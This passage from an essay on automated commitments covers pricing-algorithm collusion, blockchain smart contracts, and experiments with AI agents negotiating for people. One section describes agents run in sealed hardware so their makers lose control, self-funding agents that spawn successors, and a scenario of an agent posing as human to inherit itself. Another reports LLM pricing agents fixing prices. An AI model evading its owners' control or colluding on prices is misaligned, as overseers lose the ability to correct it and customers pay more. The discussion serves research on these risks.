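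In a typical setting the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle. That would take 16 years for a program that changed its price every ten minutes, although Calvano and colleagues note that prices start to rise much earlier. A firm could instead train its program in a simulation, but Bichler and colleagues describe work by Eschenbaum and others in which collusion broke down when programs moved from their training environment to a different market. Programs that have learned to cooperate with one partner may therefore fail to cooperate with a new one.

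### Punishment or ignorance?

Some researchers doubt that the programs had learned to punish at all. According to *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024), Den Boer and colleagues examined the same algorithm in detail and concluded that the simulations gave too little evidence that such programs systematically learn collusive strategies. Abada and Lambin blamed high prices on poor exploration. In later work that Bichler and colleagues cite, Abada and others found no collusion when Q-learning programs experimented enough.

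On this view, prices stay high because the programs never learn that undercutting is profitable. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, November 2026) proved that this can happen. Suppose Ana and Ben each install a Q-learning program whose table contains only zeros. For a trial period, the programs draw prices at random, with higher odds for prices that have done well so far. By chance, both draw €1.80 every time. The estimate for €1.80 rises, while the estimate for €1.70 stays at zero because neither program has tried it. After the trial, each program always picks the price with the highest estimate, which is €1.80. Ben's program could earn €400 a day by undercutting, but its table doesn't show this, and the program will never try a lower price, which would correct the error.

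The general proof covers any number of firms and any finite list of prices. It shows that two conditions together lock in a price. First, when experimentation ends, that price must have the highest estimate in the situations that matter from then on. Second, no alternative may have an estimate above the value of charging the locked-in price forever. Neither condition requires the estimates to be accurate.

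The competitive price can lock in the same way. If both programs had happened to draw €1.70 throughout the trial, they would have kept charging that instead. Two identical pairs of programs can therefore settle permanently on different prices because of a few random draws early on. The proof applies only if the locked-in price earns some profit, so it doesn't cover a market where competition drives profits to zero.

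Chica and colleagues calculated only a minimum probability that this happens, counting just the case where every firm draws the same price in every trial period. With two firms and 15 prices, as in Calvano and colleagues' simulations, that minimum is at most one in 50,625. The true probability could be much higher, because many other sequences of draws can lead to the same result.

The two explanations may each be right for different programs. Chica and colleagues point out that after long experimentation, a low estimate for undercutting reflects what happened when the program tried it, which may include punishment. If the program experimented only briefly, the estimate may not be based on any such experience. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, random experiments alone updated each cell about 20 times on average, and rivals did retaliate when prices fell. Ignorance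 is therefore a poor explanation of those results, though it may well explain others.

Punishment can lock in a high price even if both firms understand the situation perfectly. Lock-in caused by ignorance is easier to end, since one owner who tries a lower price will discover the mistake. But an owner whose profits are high has little reason to try, just as a state has little reason to change a demand for 60% that has always worked.

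### High prices without threats

Ana's matching program works because it would punish Ben for cutting his price. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) showed that commitment can raise prices even when neither seller's program contains a threat. In their model, one seller deploys a *no-regret* algorithm, which over time earns about as much as the best single fixed price would have. The other seller then looks for a profitable way to price against it.

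Suppose a customer buys from the cheaper of two shops and will pay at most €100. The second shop draws its price at random from a fixed schedule. For any amount *p* between €36.80 and €100, the chance that its price is above *p* is 36.8/*p*. If the first shop charges *p*, it wins the customer with that probability, so it earns €36.80 on average whatever it charges in this range. A slight change to the schedule makes a price just below €100 the best choice, and the first shop's algorithm gradually settles there. The second shop then makes the sale whenever its draw is lower, and also earns about €36.80 on average. The customer pays nearly €74 on average, even though the second shop ignores everything the first shop does and the first shop is only trying to find a good price.

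Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that any no-regret algorithm leads to high prices in this way, provided the second seller does at least as well as it would by pricing at random. Their numerical results suggest prices reach at least 74% of the monopoly level. Because both sellers profit, neither has a strong reason to change. But when both sellers used certain common no-regret algorithms in the simplest version of the market, prices fell to the competitive level. The outcome depends on the combination of programs, so it is hard to predict by testing each one alone.

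Many firms use a much simpler method, in which they fit a demand curve to their own past prices and sales and charge the price that looks most profitable, without accounting for competitors. Bichler and colleagues found little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, consider it costly and complicated to use.

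Baek and colleagues showed that the simple method can raise prices too. When two firms' prices happen to rise together, each firm loses fewer customers than it would by raising its price alone. A program that ignores the competitor therefore underestimates how much customers care about price and raises the price again. The other firm's program does the same, which keeps the two prices moving together and preserves the error. This happens when the firms start by trying similar prices, all above or all below the competitive level. If their average starting prices are the same and below that level, prices can climb to the monopoly price. Simulations based on the rental market in Greater Boston gave similar results, and the effect appeared quickly.

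*Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* by Cho and Williams (2024) models two firms that care only about present profit. Each firm's pricing program keeps revising its estimate of how the rival's price responds to its own. Prices usually stay near the competitive level. Occasionally, random shocks push both prices up together, the programs treat the coincidence as a pattern, and prices jump to the level a cartel would choose, then drift back down. These episodes become rarer with more firms.

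Researchers have also tested large language models as pricing agents. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite two experiments from 2024, one in which the models divided up a market and one in which they fixed prices, and Baek and colleagues list further work from 2025. Such agents weaken a common objection to the Q-learning results, that learning takes too long, because a model trained on text about price wars may not need 850,000 periods to learn that undercutting provokes retaliation.

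### Petrol stations in Germany

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, whose prices are public under a transparency rule. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) compared stations' margins before and after they adopted it. Clark and Ershov summarise the study in an article of the same name.

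The researchers couldn't see which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how often each station adjusted its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to the oil price and the local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures shifted sharply within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

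Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy software when its local market is already changing. Assad and colleagues therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a proxy for support from its headquarters. A decision at headquarters makes a station more likely to adopt but shouldn't depend on conditions in one town. This approach is reasonable, though it could fail if brands changed their stations in other ways at the same time.

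Adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. They were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. (Bichler and colleagues give 28% for markets with two stations, a figure from an earlier draft.)

Margins rose only at stations that had competitors. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, isolated stations should have benefited too, so the software probably weakened competition.

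How it did so is less clear. After every station in a market had adopted, each was more likely to answer a rival's price cut immediately with a cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This resembles the half of Ana's rule that deters Ben from undercutting. Assad and colleagues identified adopters partly by their faster reactions to rivals, so some increase in speed is unsurprising, but that doesn't explain why stations reacted faster only to cuts. The pattern fits matching or punishment better than it fits programs that never learned about undercutting, although Chica and colleagues consider their own mechanism consistent with the results too.

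The stations may also have used the same program. Harrington (2024) notes that German stations widely adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. If competitors in a town all bought the same product, its designer may have influenced their prices more than anything the programs learned from one another did. Nobody outside the companies knows which stations used which software.

### What the law can reach

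Ana's matching program is probably legal in the United States. American law against price fixing applies only when firms have made an agreement, and two firms that keep prices high just by watching each other haven't made one. Hartline and colleagues quote a 1993 Supreme Court decision that described this *tacit collusion* as "not in itself unlawful". Courts have had trouble finding a remedy, because they can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react when it sets prices.

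Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, argued that programs that collude without human intervention do not violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal law on collusion. Chica and colleagues described the law the same way in November 2026. Algorithms that never communicate can generally charge prices above the competitive level without breaking American law.

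The algorithmic cases that have reached American courts involve something closer to an agreement. In *United States v. Topkins*, poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code to carry out the agreement. In *United States v. RealPage*, the Justice Department alleged that landlords coordinated rents through software that pooled their private data. Clark and Ershov mention more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage in 2022 and 2023, and a similar one against hotel operators in Las Vegas. In cases like *RealPage*, the software company may be a hub that coordinates its customers, even if they never speak to one another.

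Proposed legislation takes the same approach. The Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, which Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced in February 2024, focuses on algorithms that use competitors' non-public data. Ana's program reads a price that Ben displays to every passing driver, so a rule about private data would not affect it. Cho and Williams see the bill as one sign of growing interest in changing the law, which the European Union and the OECD have also discussed. Germany's Monopolies Commission suggested in 2018 that if evidence of harm emerged, firms might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to an infringement, and that outside software suppliers might share liability.

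A broader law would need a way to tell a collusive algorithm from a competitive one. One proposal is to put a program in a simulated market, make a rival cut its price and see whether the program retaliates, much as Calvano and colleagues did. This test would catch Ana's program, but it would miss programs that charge high prices because they have not learned to compete, since those programs don't retaliate.

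Hartline and colleagues propose an audit of the data a pricing program collects while running. The auditor checks whether the seller could have earned much more by consistently replacing one of its prices with another, such as charging €1.70 every time it charged €1.80. If so, the seller fails. The seller also has to collect enough data to show that it looked for better prices, so a program that never tried undercutting could not pass. But the audit is reliable only if every seller passes it. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed that if one seller uses an algorithm that meets this standard and the other doesn't, prices can still rise close to the monopoly level.

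Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also suggest that a court might one day treat a published algorithm as a message to competitors, since whoever deploys it has committed to the threats it contains. If courts accepted this, a visible commitment would be easier to prosecute than a hidden one. Firms would then have a reason to hide their rules, although a rule that rivals can't see is less useful as a commitment.

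### Price wars and other conflicts

Pricing algorithms provide the best available evidence on how automated delegates behave when they meet repeatedly. This evidence counts somewhat against premise 4, that delegates will make incompatible demands. In most of these models and simulations, the programs reached terms that suited both owners, and customers paid higher prices. Similar delegates working for two states might also settle easily and leave a third state worse off.

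But Ana and Ben share an interest that many rivals lack. Both prefer €1.80 to €1.70, so their programs mostly have to find a way to cooperate. When two parties divide 100, no outcome is better for both than an equal split. Pricing becomes more like dividing 100 when one firm has lower costs, because the firms then have to settle who gets more of the extra profit. Calvano and colleagues also tested this case, and the programs did bargain in a loose sense. They still reached high prices, but the less efficient firm got a disproportionate share of the gains, and the firms' total profit was lower than it could have been.

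The pricing programs could also learn from repeated failures because each one did little damage. A price war in the simulations cost one firm a few per cent of its profits and ended within a few periods, so the programs could go through thousands of them. Customers usually welcome price wars, too. Two automated defence systems could not fight a thousand wars to learn how to restore peace, and a principal who delegates a single irreversible threat to a machine gives it no chance to learn from the result.

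The commitments are weak as well. Ana's contract runs for a month, and even the prices that Chica and colleagues call permanent last only until somebody replaces the program. A pricing rule that stays in place longer usually does so because it makes money, and an owner who started losing money could drop it within days. Courts and regulators could also order both firms to change their software, if legislators gave them the power. Two states whose machines had made incompatible demands would have no higher authority to give that order.

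## Smart contracts as commitments that run themselves

Ana could drop her pricing rule after a month, but a *smart contract* can bind her for as long as she likes. A smart contract is a program that has its own address on a blockchain and can hold money. Gudmundsson and Hougaard explain in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) that people can deposit funds in such a program and write rules for how it will use the money in response to what others do.

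Suppose Ana wants to give her nephew €500 on his eighteenth birthday. She converts the money into digital tokens and puts them in a smart contract that will release them to his account on or after that date. The contract runs only when it receives a message, but anyone can send one, so the nephew does so on his birthday. The contract checks the date and transfers the tokens. Ana doesn't have to approve the payment, and she can't stop it, even if they have quarrelled since. She can't edit the code, and she can't switch it off either, because thousands of independent computers run it.

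### A deposit that Ana loses below 60

Ana and Ben are dividing 100 again, this time 100 tokens in a joint account on a blockchain. The account pays out when both of them sign the same division. Before they start talking, Ana places a contract on the blockchain and deposits 60 tokens of her own. The contract follows three rules:

1. If the joint account pays Ana less than 60 before June 1, the contract destroys her deposit.
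2. If the joint account pays her 60 or more, she gets the deposit back at once.
3. If there is no agreement by June 1, she gets the deposit back then.

If Ben offers 40, accepting would gain Ana 40 but lose her 60, so she should refuse. The same goes for any offer below 60. Ben gets 40 if he meets her minimum and nothing if he doesn't, so he should meet it. Schelling's house buyer made a bet for the same purpose, but Ben has no third party he could pay to release Ana.

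The deposit has to be large enough. If it were only 45, Ben could offer 46. Ana would lose the deposit but still come out one token ahead, so she should accept, and Ben would keep 54. The joint account also has to close by June 1. Otherwise, Ben can wait until Ana has her deposit back and then bargain with her as usual.

Ben can check much more here than he could with an autopilot or a secret bunker. Anyone can inspect the code and balance of a contract on a public blockchain at any time. Ben can see that the contract holds the 60 tokens, that Ana can't withdraw them early, and what would destroy them. He should also check that the contract destroys the deposit rather than paying it to another account, which might be Ana's, since people can open accounts without identifying themselves.

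But Ben can't see what happens off the blockchain, where a rich friend may have promised to refund Ana's deposit if she loses it. The contract doesn't track side payments either, so Ben could offer to sign a 60–40 division if Ana gives him 20 in cash. The contract would record a payment of 60 to Ana and return her deposit, though she would end up with only 40. If Ben doesn't trust her to hand over the cash, he can ask her to put 20 tokens in a second contract that pays him as soon as the division goes through.

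Ana's deposit therefore commits her to a recorded 60–40 division, which may differ from the real one. This is still unusually good evidence for premise 3 of the argument for early lock-in, that other parties can see a machine will hold to its demand. It works best when everything of value in the deal is on the blockchain.

### Why it matters whose contract comes first

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) represents a game as a tree that branches wherever a player has a choice. A player who places a smart contract removes some of their own later branches, and everyone else can see which ones. An empty threat becomes credible if the player has removed every alternative to carrying it out.

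Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, give an extreme example. One player chooses whether to give a coin to a second player, who can then trigger nuclear annihilation. The second player wouldn't destroy the world over a coin, so the first player keeps it. But if the second player has already set up a smart contract that triggers annihilation unless the coin arrives, the first player hands it over.

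The order of the contracts decides who wins. If the coin's owner goes first and locks it away permanently, a threat can't obtain it, so a rational opponent won't make one. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach note that going first is never a disadvantage in their model, because the first player can always place an empty contract. The first contract can also set terms for later ones. For example, Ana's contract could commit her to accept 50 if Ben's contract commits him to do the same, and to demand 60 otherwise. The same incentive to commit first drives Kokotajlo's commitment races, except that here a public ledger records the order.

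With three parties, a contract can also protect someone from a threat if it is placed early enough. In an example adapted from Landis and Schwartzbach, Ana says that unless Ben gives in, she will leave the decision to a third person, Cleo. Everyone knows Cleo would pick the outcome Ben likes least, so Ben gives in, which is the worst result for Cleo. Cleo could have prevented this by placing a contract before Ana did, committing herself to a choice Ben would accept if Ana ever made that threat. Ben would then have had no reason to give in. If Cleo places her contract last, she can't help Ben, because he and Ana have already committed and she would only be binding herself to a choice she doesn't want.

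Landis and Schwartzbach use the term *Stackelberg attack* for using such a contract to do better or make others do worse. The name comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a dominant firm that commits before its rival moves. Their *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (2023) applies the idea to auctions in which users bid to have their transactions added to a blockchain.

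Suppose three people each want one of two identical spaces. They value a space at €30, €50 and €75 respectively, and they know one another's valuations. The two highest bidders win and pay what they bid. Normally the two people who value a space most each bid just over €30, and the third drops out.

Now suppose the €75 bidder places the first contract. It bids two cents if both others commit to bidding one cent, and just over €30 if they don't. The others then tie for the second space and draw lots. The €50 bidder gains €25 on average, compared with €20 in the normal auction, so both accept, and the seller earns three cents.

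The €30 bidder can do this too, by threatening to bid just over €50. Carrying out that threat would cost the bidder €20, but the contract would carry it out anyway. The table shows what each person gains on average, ignoring the cents.

| Who places the first contract | €30 bidder | €50 bidder | €75 bidder | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €0 | €20 | €45 | €60 |
| €30 bidder | €30 | €25 | €37.50 | €0 |
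| €50 bidder (the attack fails) | €0 | €20 | €45 | €60 |
| €75 bidder | €15 | €25 | €75 | €0 |

The attack fails for the €50 bidder because the €75 bidder would rather pay €30 than take a chance in the lottery. Landis and Schwartzbach proved that when there are many bidders and their valuations are spread evenly over a range, the attack almost always works if bidders outnumber spaces by less than about 53%. It can work even if some bidders don't know about it. This weakness is theoretical, and real bidders can only estimate what a space is worth to others.

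Real parties might also be unable to work out what their contracts will lead to. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach found a fast way to work this out for two contracts when every move is visible, but proved that the general problem is computationally intractable. So people could bind themselves in a network of contracts without knowing what they had agreed to.

A public ledger makes one kind of collision easier to avoid. Schelling's letters could cross in the post, but a blockchain puts contracts in a definite order, so Ben could write his to check for Ana's before it locks his deposit. He may prefer to omit this check for the same reason he might leave his mail unopened.

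### Escrow and assurance contracts

Smart contracts have good uses that rely on the same machinery. One is *escrow*, where a third party holds a buyer's payment until the goods arrive. A contract can take the third party's place. Landis and Schwartzbach describe a design for digital goods, which works like this for a file that costs €60 and is worth €100 to the buyer:

1. The seller publishes a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the file, and deposits €20.
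2. The buyer deposits €80, which is the price plus €20.
3. The seller sends the file to the contract, and the buyer accepts it or disputes it.
4. If the buyer accepts, the seller gets €80 and the buyer gets €20 back.
5. If the buyer disputes, the contract computes the file's fingerprint. It pays the €80 to the seller if the fingerprint matches and returns it to the buyer if it doesn't.

Two strangers can use a smart contract to trade without trusting each other or paying a lawyer. Whoever cheats loses a deposit, so both do best by being honest.

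However, the seller might first place another contract that sends the wrong file unless the buyer commits to disputing the right one. A buyer who agrees loses the €20 deposit but gets a €100 file for €80. A buyer who refuses gets the money back and no file, so the buyer should agree. The attack takes some malice, since the seller gains nothing from it, but it shows that a contract that is safe on its own can be unsafe alongside another. Landis and Schwartzbach found that a different escrow contract resists such attacks. It sends disputes to an outside referee who sometimes makes mistakes, so a seller who provokes a false dispute might lose it.

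An *assurance contract* takes people's money for a shared project only if enough others contribute. Gudmundsson and Hougaard propose a flexible version. Suppose three towns want a flood barrier and can each pay up to €10 million, but each would rather let the others pay. Each town deposits €10 million and commits to paying the average of what the other two pay, rounded down to a whole million. If all three do this, they can all end up paying the full €10 million.

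If one town refuses to pay anything, the others don't end up paying for it. Each averages €10 million with zero and lowers its payment to €5 million, then averages that with zero and lowers it to €2 million, and so on until nobody pays. The town that refused gets no barrier, so it has a good reason to join. A coordinating contract would do this arithmetic before any money moved, then make the payments and return the rest of the deposits.

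The same approach helps when a project is only as good as its weakest part, such as a dyke that several villages build in sections. In experiments with such projects, people often contribute too little because they expect someone else to do the same. If each village commits to matching the lowest contribution among the others, it can promise to build a high section without the risk of being the only one to do so.

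These schemes depend on compatible commitments. If one town committed to copying its neighbour's payment and the neighbour committed to doing the opposite, no pair of payments would satisfy both rules. Gudmundsson and Hougaard treat this as worse than any agreement, but their model doesn't cover what would happen next. They also assume that people judge a set of rules by the best outcome it allows. But the rules in the flood barrier example would also be satisfied if nobody paid anything.

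Public contracts also make threats easier to verify, which weakens Leskelä's reason for expecting AI systems to commit to cooperation more easily than to extortion. Ben can read Ana's contract in a few minutes, and after that he can't easily pretend he doesn't believe her.

### Problems with using blockchains for AI cooperation

Much research on cooperation between AI systems assumes that the systems can make commitments others will believe. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, argue that blockchains show how this assumption can fail when money is at stake. They work for organisations such as Flashbots and the Ethereum Foundation, so they have a professional interest in the technology, but most of their examples reflect badly on it.

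The party that adds transactions to a blockchain usually sees them first and chooses their order. It can simulate what a customer's trade will do, then insert its own trade just before or after it and take some of the profit. The same party could also sell the chance to commit first. If Ana's contract is waiting in the queue, Ben might pay to have his added before it.

Mediators create a similar problem. Sun and colleagues describe two drivers at a crossing who agree to follow random signals from a mediator. Each driver's payoff averages about 4.3. A driver who bribes the mediator to send the most favourable signal gets 7, which is enough to pay the bribe and still come out ahead. The other driver can't prove the signal was dishonest, because it looks the same as an unlucky one.

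Parties can also cheat without breaking a commitment. A car's owner could modify it to misread the signals, and it would then follow the wrong ones. An agent could flood the network with traffic to stop a rival's commitment from arriving. In some experiments with AI agents that learn to propose contracts, one agent took nearly all the gains from cooperation. Cheating is harder to catch when agents keep their code secret, because a mediator then has to vouch for the code and may take a bribe.

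Sun and colleagues describe two ways to ensure that an agent keeps a commitment. Cryptography can prove that a particular program ran, but in 2023 this made even small neural networks 10 to 20 times slower. Most real systems instead detected violations and punished them. Punishment fails when breaking one commitment earns more than the penalty, and one such incident led to a loss of $20 million.

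This limitation matters for early lock-in because Ana's deposit shares it. The 60-token deposit holds her to 60% when she is dividing 100 tokens, but it won't influence her if she later bargains with Ben over a million. A commitment that works through a fixed penalty gets weaker as the stakes grow, so it could carry a policy from a gas field to the Moon only if somebody kept adding to the deposit. A contract that controls the signature itself and can't sign for less than 60% doesn't have this limitation.

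### How firmly the code binds

The code of a smart contract doesn't change, but it can give somebody the power to change what the contract does. Ana could include an instruction that lets the holder of a digital key lower her minimum or withdraw the deposit. She could also have her contract pass every request to a second program that she can replace later. Developers have an honest reason to build contracts this way, because otherwise they couldn't repair mistakes. Ben can find such an arrangement if he reads the code carefully, but he can't tell from the code who has the key. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the two technologies interact, notes that many cryptocurrency projects are decentralised in name only.

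Even without a key, the people who run a blockchain can agree to overrule a contract. In 2016, someone exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran on Ethereum smart contracts, and diverted a large share of its money. Most of the network then switched to a new version of the ledger that let investors recover their funds. Some users objected that this broke the promise of unstoppable code and kept using the old version. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) uses this case to show how hard it is to halt even one contract.

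The case also shows that people could still override a contract by splitting Ethereum in two, although no single person controlled that override. They are unlikely to use it for a sum as small as Ana's 60 tokens. A commitment that threatened a catastrophe would give them a much better reason, but they would have to notice the threat in time. A new version of the ledger can also restore only what the ledger records, so it could return investors' tokens but not undo a missile launch.

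Many contracts also depend on information from outside the blockchain, which is delivered by a service called an *oracle*. Allen and colleagues explain that an oracle can guarantee that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it rained. If the two states with the gas field used deposits to enforce their demands, an oracle would have to report what their treaty said, and whoever controlled that report could trigger or prevent the penalty.

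That dependence gives people another way to intervene, because oracles could refuse requests from contracts that look dangerous. Allen and colleagues warn, however, that somebody could set up a rogue oracle that served everyone. Hu and Fangting add that the companies behind *stablecoins*, tokens tied to the value of ordinary money, can freeze them. If Ana's deposit were in stablecoins, the issuer could interfere with her commitment even though she couldn't.

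A smart contract is also limited to the assets it controls. It can destroy a state's tokens, but it can't close a valve unless someone has built one that the contract can operate. The more dangerous commitments in the argument for early lock-in would need such equipment, and its owner could usually disconnect it.

### AI agents sealed against their owners

Companies already offer tools that let AI agents use smart contracts. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) lists several, including Coinbase's AgentKit, which lets agents manage digital wallets and place contracts on a blockchain. An agent with these tools could set up a deposit like Ana's. The agent's owner could normally still change it or take back its keys.

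The makers of an agent named TEE_HEE tried to give up that control. The agent launched on October 29, 2024, according to Phala's *truth of AI Agent*. It ran inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a computer chip that is meant to keep out even the machine's owner. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes how the agent took over an X account. It generated new passwords for the account and the email address behind it, removed any linked phone number and logged everyone else out. It also created the key to its own cryptocurrency wallet, and the key never left the chip.

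Outsiders could check this through *remote attestation*, in which the chip issues a signed certificate identifying the software it is running. They could compare the certificate with the published code. The certificate also named the X account, and the program could produce it only after changing the password, so it was evidence that the makers no longer had access to the account.

The makers kept some control, however. They could cut the power to the one machine that ran the agent, and the program would reveal the passwords to them after seven days. The language model that wrote the posts ran elsewhere, and the makers had to trust an outside company to run it faithfully. Even if the model had been on the chip, the certificate would have identified it without showing what it would agree to. Sealed hardware therefore suits a simple signing device better than a whole negotiator.

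Spore.fun, which also launched in 2024, went further. According to Hu and Fangting, its agents have their own wallets in sealed hardware, issue tokens to pay for the computing they use, and create successor agents. People still have some influence. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes how an agent can produce two offspring once its token reaches a set value, and how people who own the token vote on the offspring's traits.

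Hu and Fangting ask what happens to such agents when their owners die or lose their keys. An agent that runs out of money stops, but anyone can revive it by topping up its wallet, even decades later. They imagine a rule from 2035 that requires every agent on Ethereum to have a human owner and an heir, then look for ways around it. In their last scenario, an agent poses as a human and inherits itself. The wallets and sealed hardware in these scenarios already exist.

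TEE_HEE posted on social media and Spore.fun's agents traded tokens, so neither tested whether a sealed agent would hold to a demand when an opponent refused it. Both projects show that some people will give up control of a machine in a way that others can check, at least when little is at stake. By contrast, *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that the wallets of agents that handle payments have spending caps, time limits, human approval for some transactions and a way to revoke access in an emergency. These controls would weaken an agent's threats, just as an override weakened Ana's.

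## AI agents that negotiate for people

A smart contract can reject any offer below 60, but it can't make a counteroffer or detect that the other side would pay more for an earlier delivery. A language model can do both, which makes it a more useful negotiator, but an opponent can also argue with it. An AI agent works as a commitment device only if it follows its principal's instructions whatever the opponent says, the opponent can find out what those instructions are, and the deal it reaches binds the principal.

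### People who bargain through programs

Celso de Melo and colleagues found that people bargain more fairly through a programmed agent. Their experiments used simple programs and predate language models that could negotiate. Premise 1 of the argument for early lock-in suggests that players would use the programs to hold out for more, but they did the opposite.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* describes related experiments in which a group has to reach a shared target or risk losing money. Groups succeeded more often when members acted through agents they had chosen or programmed. In one version, players could revise their programs during the game. They still aimed for the target, and a bad first round seemed to discourage them less than people who played without a program. Delegating to a program may therefore help people keep pursuing a goal even when they can change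 the program.

Most participants still said they would rather play for themselves, perhaps because the agents' owners ended up with very unequal gains. In other experiments covered by the same review, people were more likely to cheat when they delegated to a machine, and they preferred agents designed to let them cheat without explicitly ordering it. The fair choices in de Melo and colleagues' games are therefore weak evidence that a company or a government would program an agent to make a fair demand.

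### The price of keeping control

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) offered 243 people three kinds of help from the same AI model. Participants played in groups of three, taking turns to propose trades of coloured chips, such as seven red for three green. The chips had a different, private value for each player. In one game, an Advisor suggested a trade before the player chose. In another, a Coach commented on the player's own idea. In the third, a Delegate made the move for the player. Players could act without the AI on any turn.

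Only 19% of participants liked the game with the Delegate best, while 44% preferred the Advisor. Yet groups earned significantly more than they would have without AI only when they had access to the Delegate. In all three games, the AI proposed more valuable trades than people did. But when people could edit or reject its suggestions, they often did, and returned to the cautious trades that players make without AI.

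This counts somewhat against premise 1, since many people preferred control even where delegating would have helped their group. The Delegate also earned its money by finding trades that suited both sides, and never had to refuse to compromise. Even players who weren't using it gained 21.6% more surplus, because they received better offers.

Players could not have used the Delegate to make a credible threat, because they chose privately on each turn whether to use it. An opponent couldn't tell whether a proposal came from the Delegate, and the player could take back control on the next move.

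### Claude agents in an office market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell belongings for them in December 2025. Each employee first spent less than ten minutes telling the company's Claude model what they wanted to buy or sell, at what price, and how it should negotiate. Each agent then had $100 to spend in a marketplace on Slack, the company's messaging system. The agents posted items, haggled and closed deals without asking the employees for approval.

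The AI agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to hand over the goods. One employee had bought a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The deals held because Anthropic had promised in advance to carry them out, and the participants were colleagues who had volunteered. This is a much easier test than a sale to a stranger who might refuse to pay.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and told people only afterwards which one counted. In two versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. This let Anthropic compare the effect of a better model with the effect of telling an agent to bargain hard. The typical item sold for $12.

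| | Price when selling | Price when buying |
|---|---|---|
| Opus instead of Haiku | $2.68 higher | $2.45 lower |
| Aggressive instructions | about $1 higher, not significant | $0.56 higher, not significant |

In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. But people with Haiku, the weaker model, didn't notice they were doing worse. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results Haiku got them.

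This matters for premise 5, that some bargaining policies last a long time. People can correct a bad policy only if they notice it is bad, and these owners had little to compare their results with.

Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices, the remaining $1 difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 75 cents to a gain of $2.65. The upper end of that range is about as large as the effect of a better model.

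The agents did respond to their owners' instructions. One employee asked for an exasperated cowboy who was down on his luck, and his agent played the part throughout its negotiations, weeping, doffing its hat and gazing into the sunset. An order to "negotiate hard and lowball at first" is also an instruction about style. Unlike the fixed demand for 60 in the games between Ana and Ben, it doesn't set a figure that the agent must never go below.

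### Ruthless book traders

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a more controlled follow-up experiment. Employees in six offices each brought in a book they no longer wanted, chatted with Claude about their tastes for about five minutes, and sent an agent to trade for something better. According to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, 201 people took part. Half the agents had orders to be ruthless, and the other half also had to try to get everyone a book they would like. Anthropic then reran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions.

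Ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas replacing Haiku with Opus added 0.12. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* adds that the more considerate agents accepted a less attractive book twice as often. So the instructions changed how the agents behaved, even though the ruthless ones gained little.

Those scores measure success against the agent's own estimate of what its owner wanted. When Anthropic had people rank ten books, the agent's ranking agreed with the person's on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45, compared with 22 or 23 for random guessing. Anthropic considered this surprisingly good for such a short chat. But an agent that understands its owner this poorly could bargain hard for the wrong book, and being firm would make that worse.

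### Warmth, toughness and trickery

Instructions mattered more in a tournament that MIT researchers organised. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited people from around the world to write instructions for AI negotiators, then had every agent negotiate with every other. The agents bargained over a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer, and could walk away without a deal. The published study covers more than 180,000 negotiations.

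All the agents in the early version ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers picked partly because it followed written instructions faithfully. They scored each set of instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and concern for the other side, and for dominance. Warm agents reached more deals, but in the negotiations that ended in a deal, they got less and dominant agents got more.

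A tough agent can therefore get more from each deal but less overall, because it makes fewer deals. For example, an agent that got 60 out of 100 in each deal but made a deal only 70% of the time would average 42, while a friendlier agent that got 50 and made a deal 90% of the time would average 45. In the lease and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade one term for another, warm agents came out ahead overall. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* summarises the tournament the same way.

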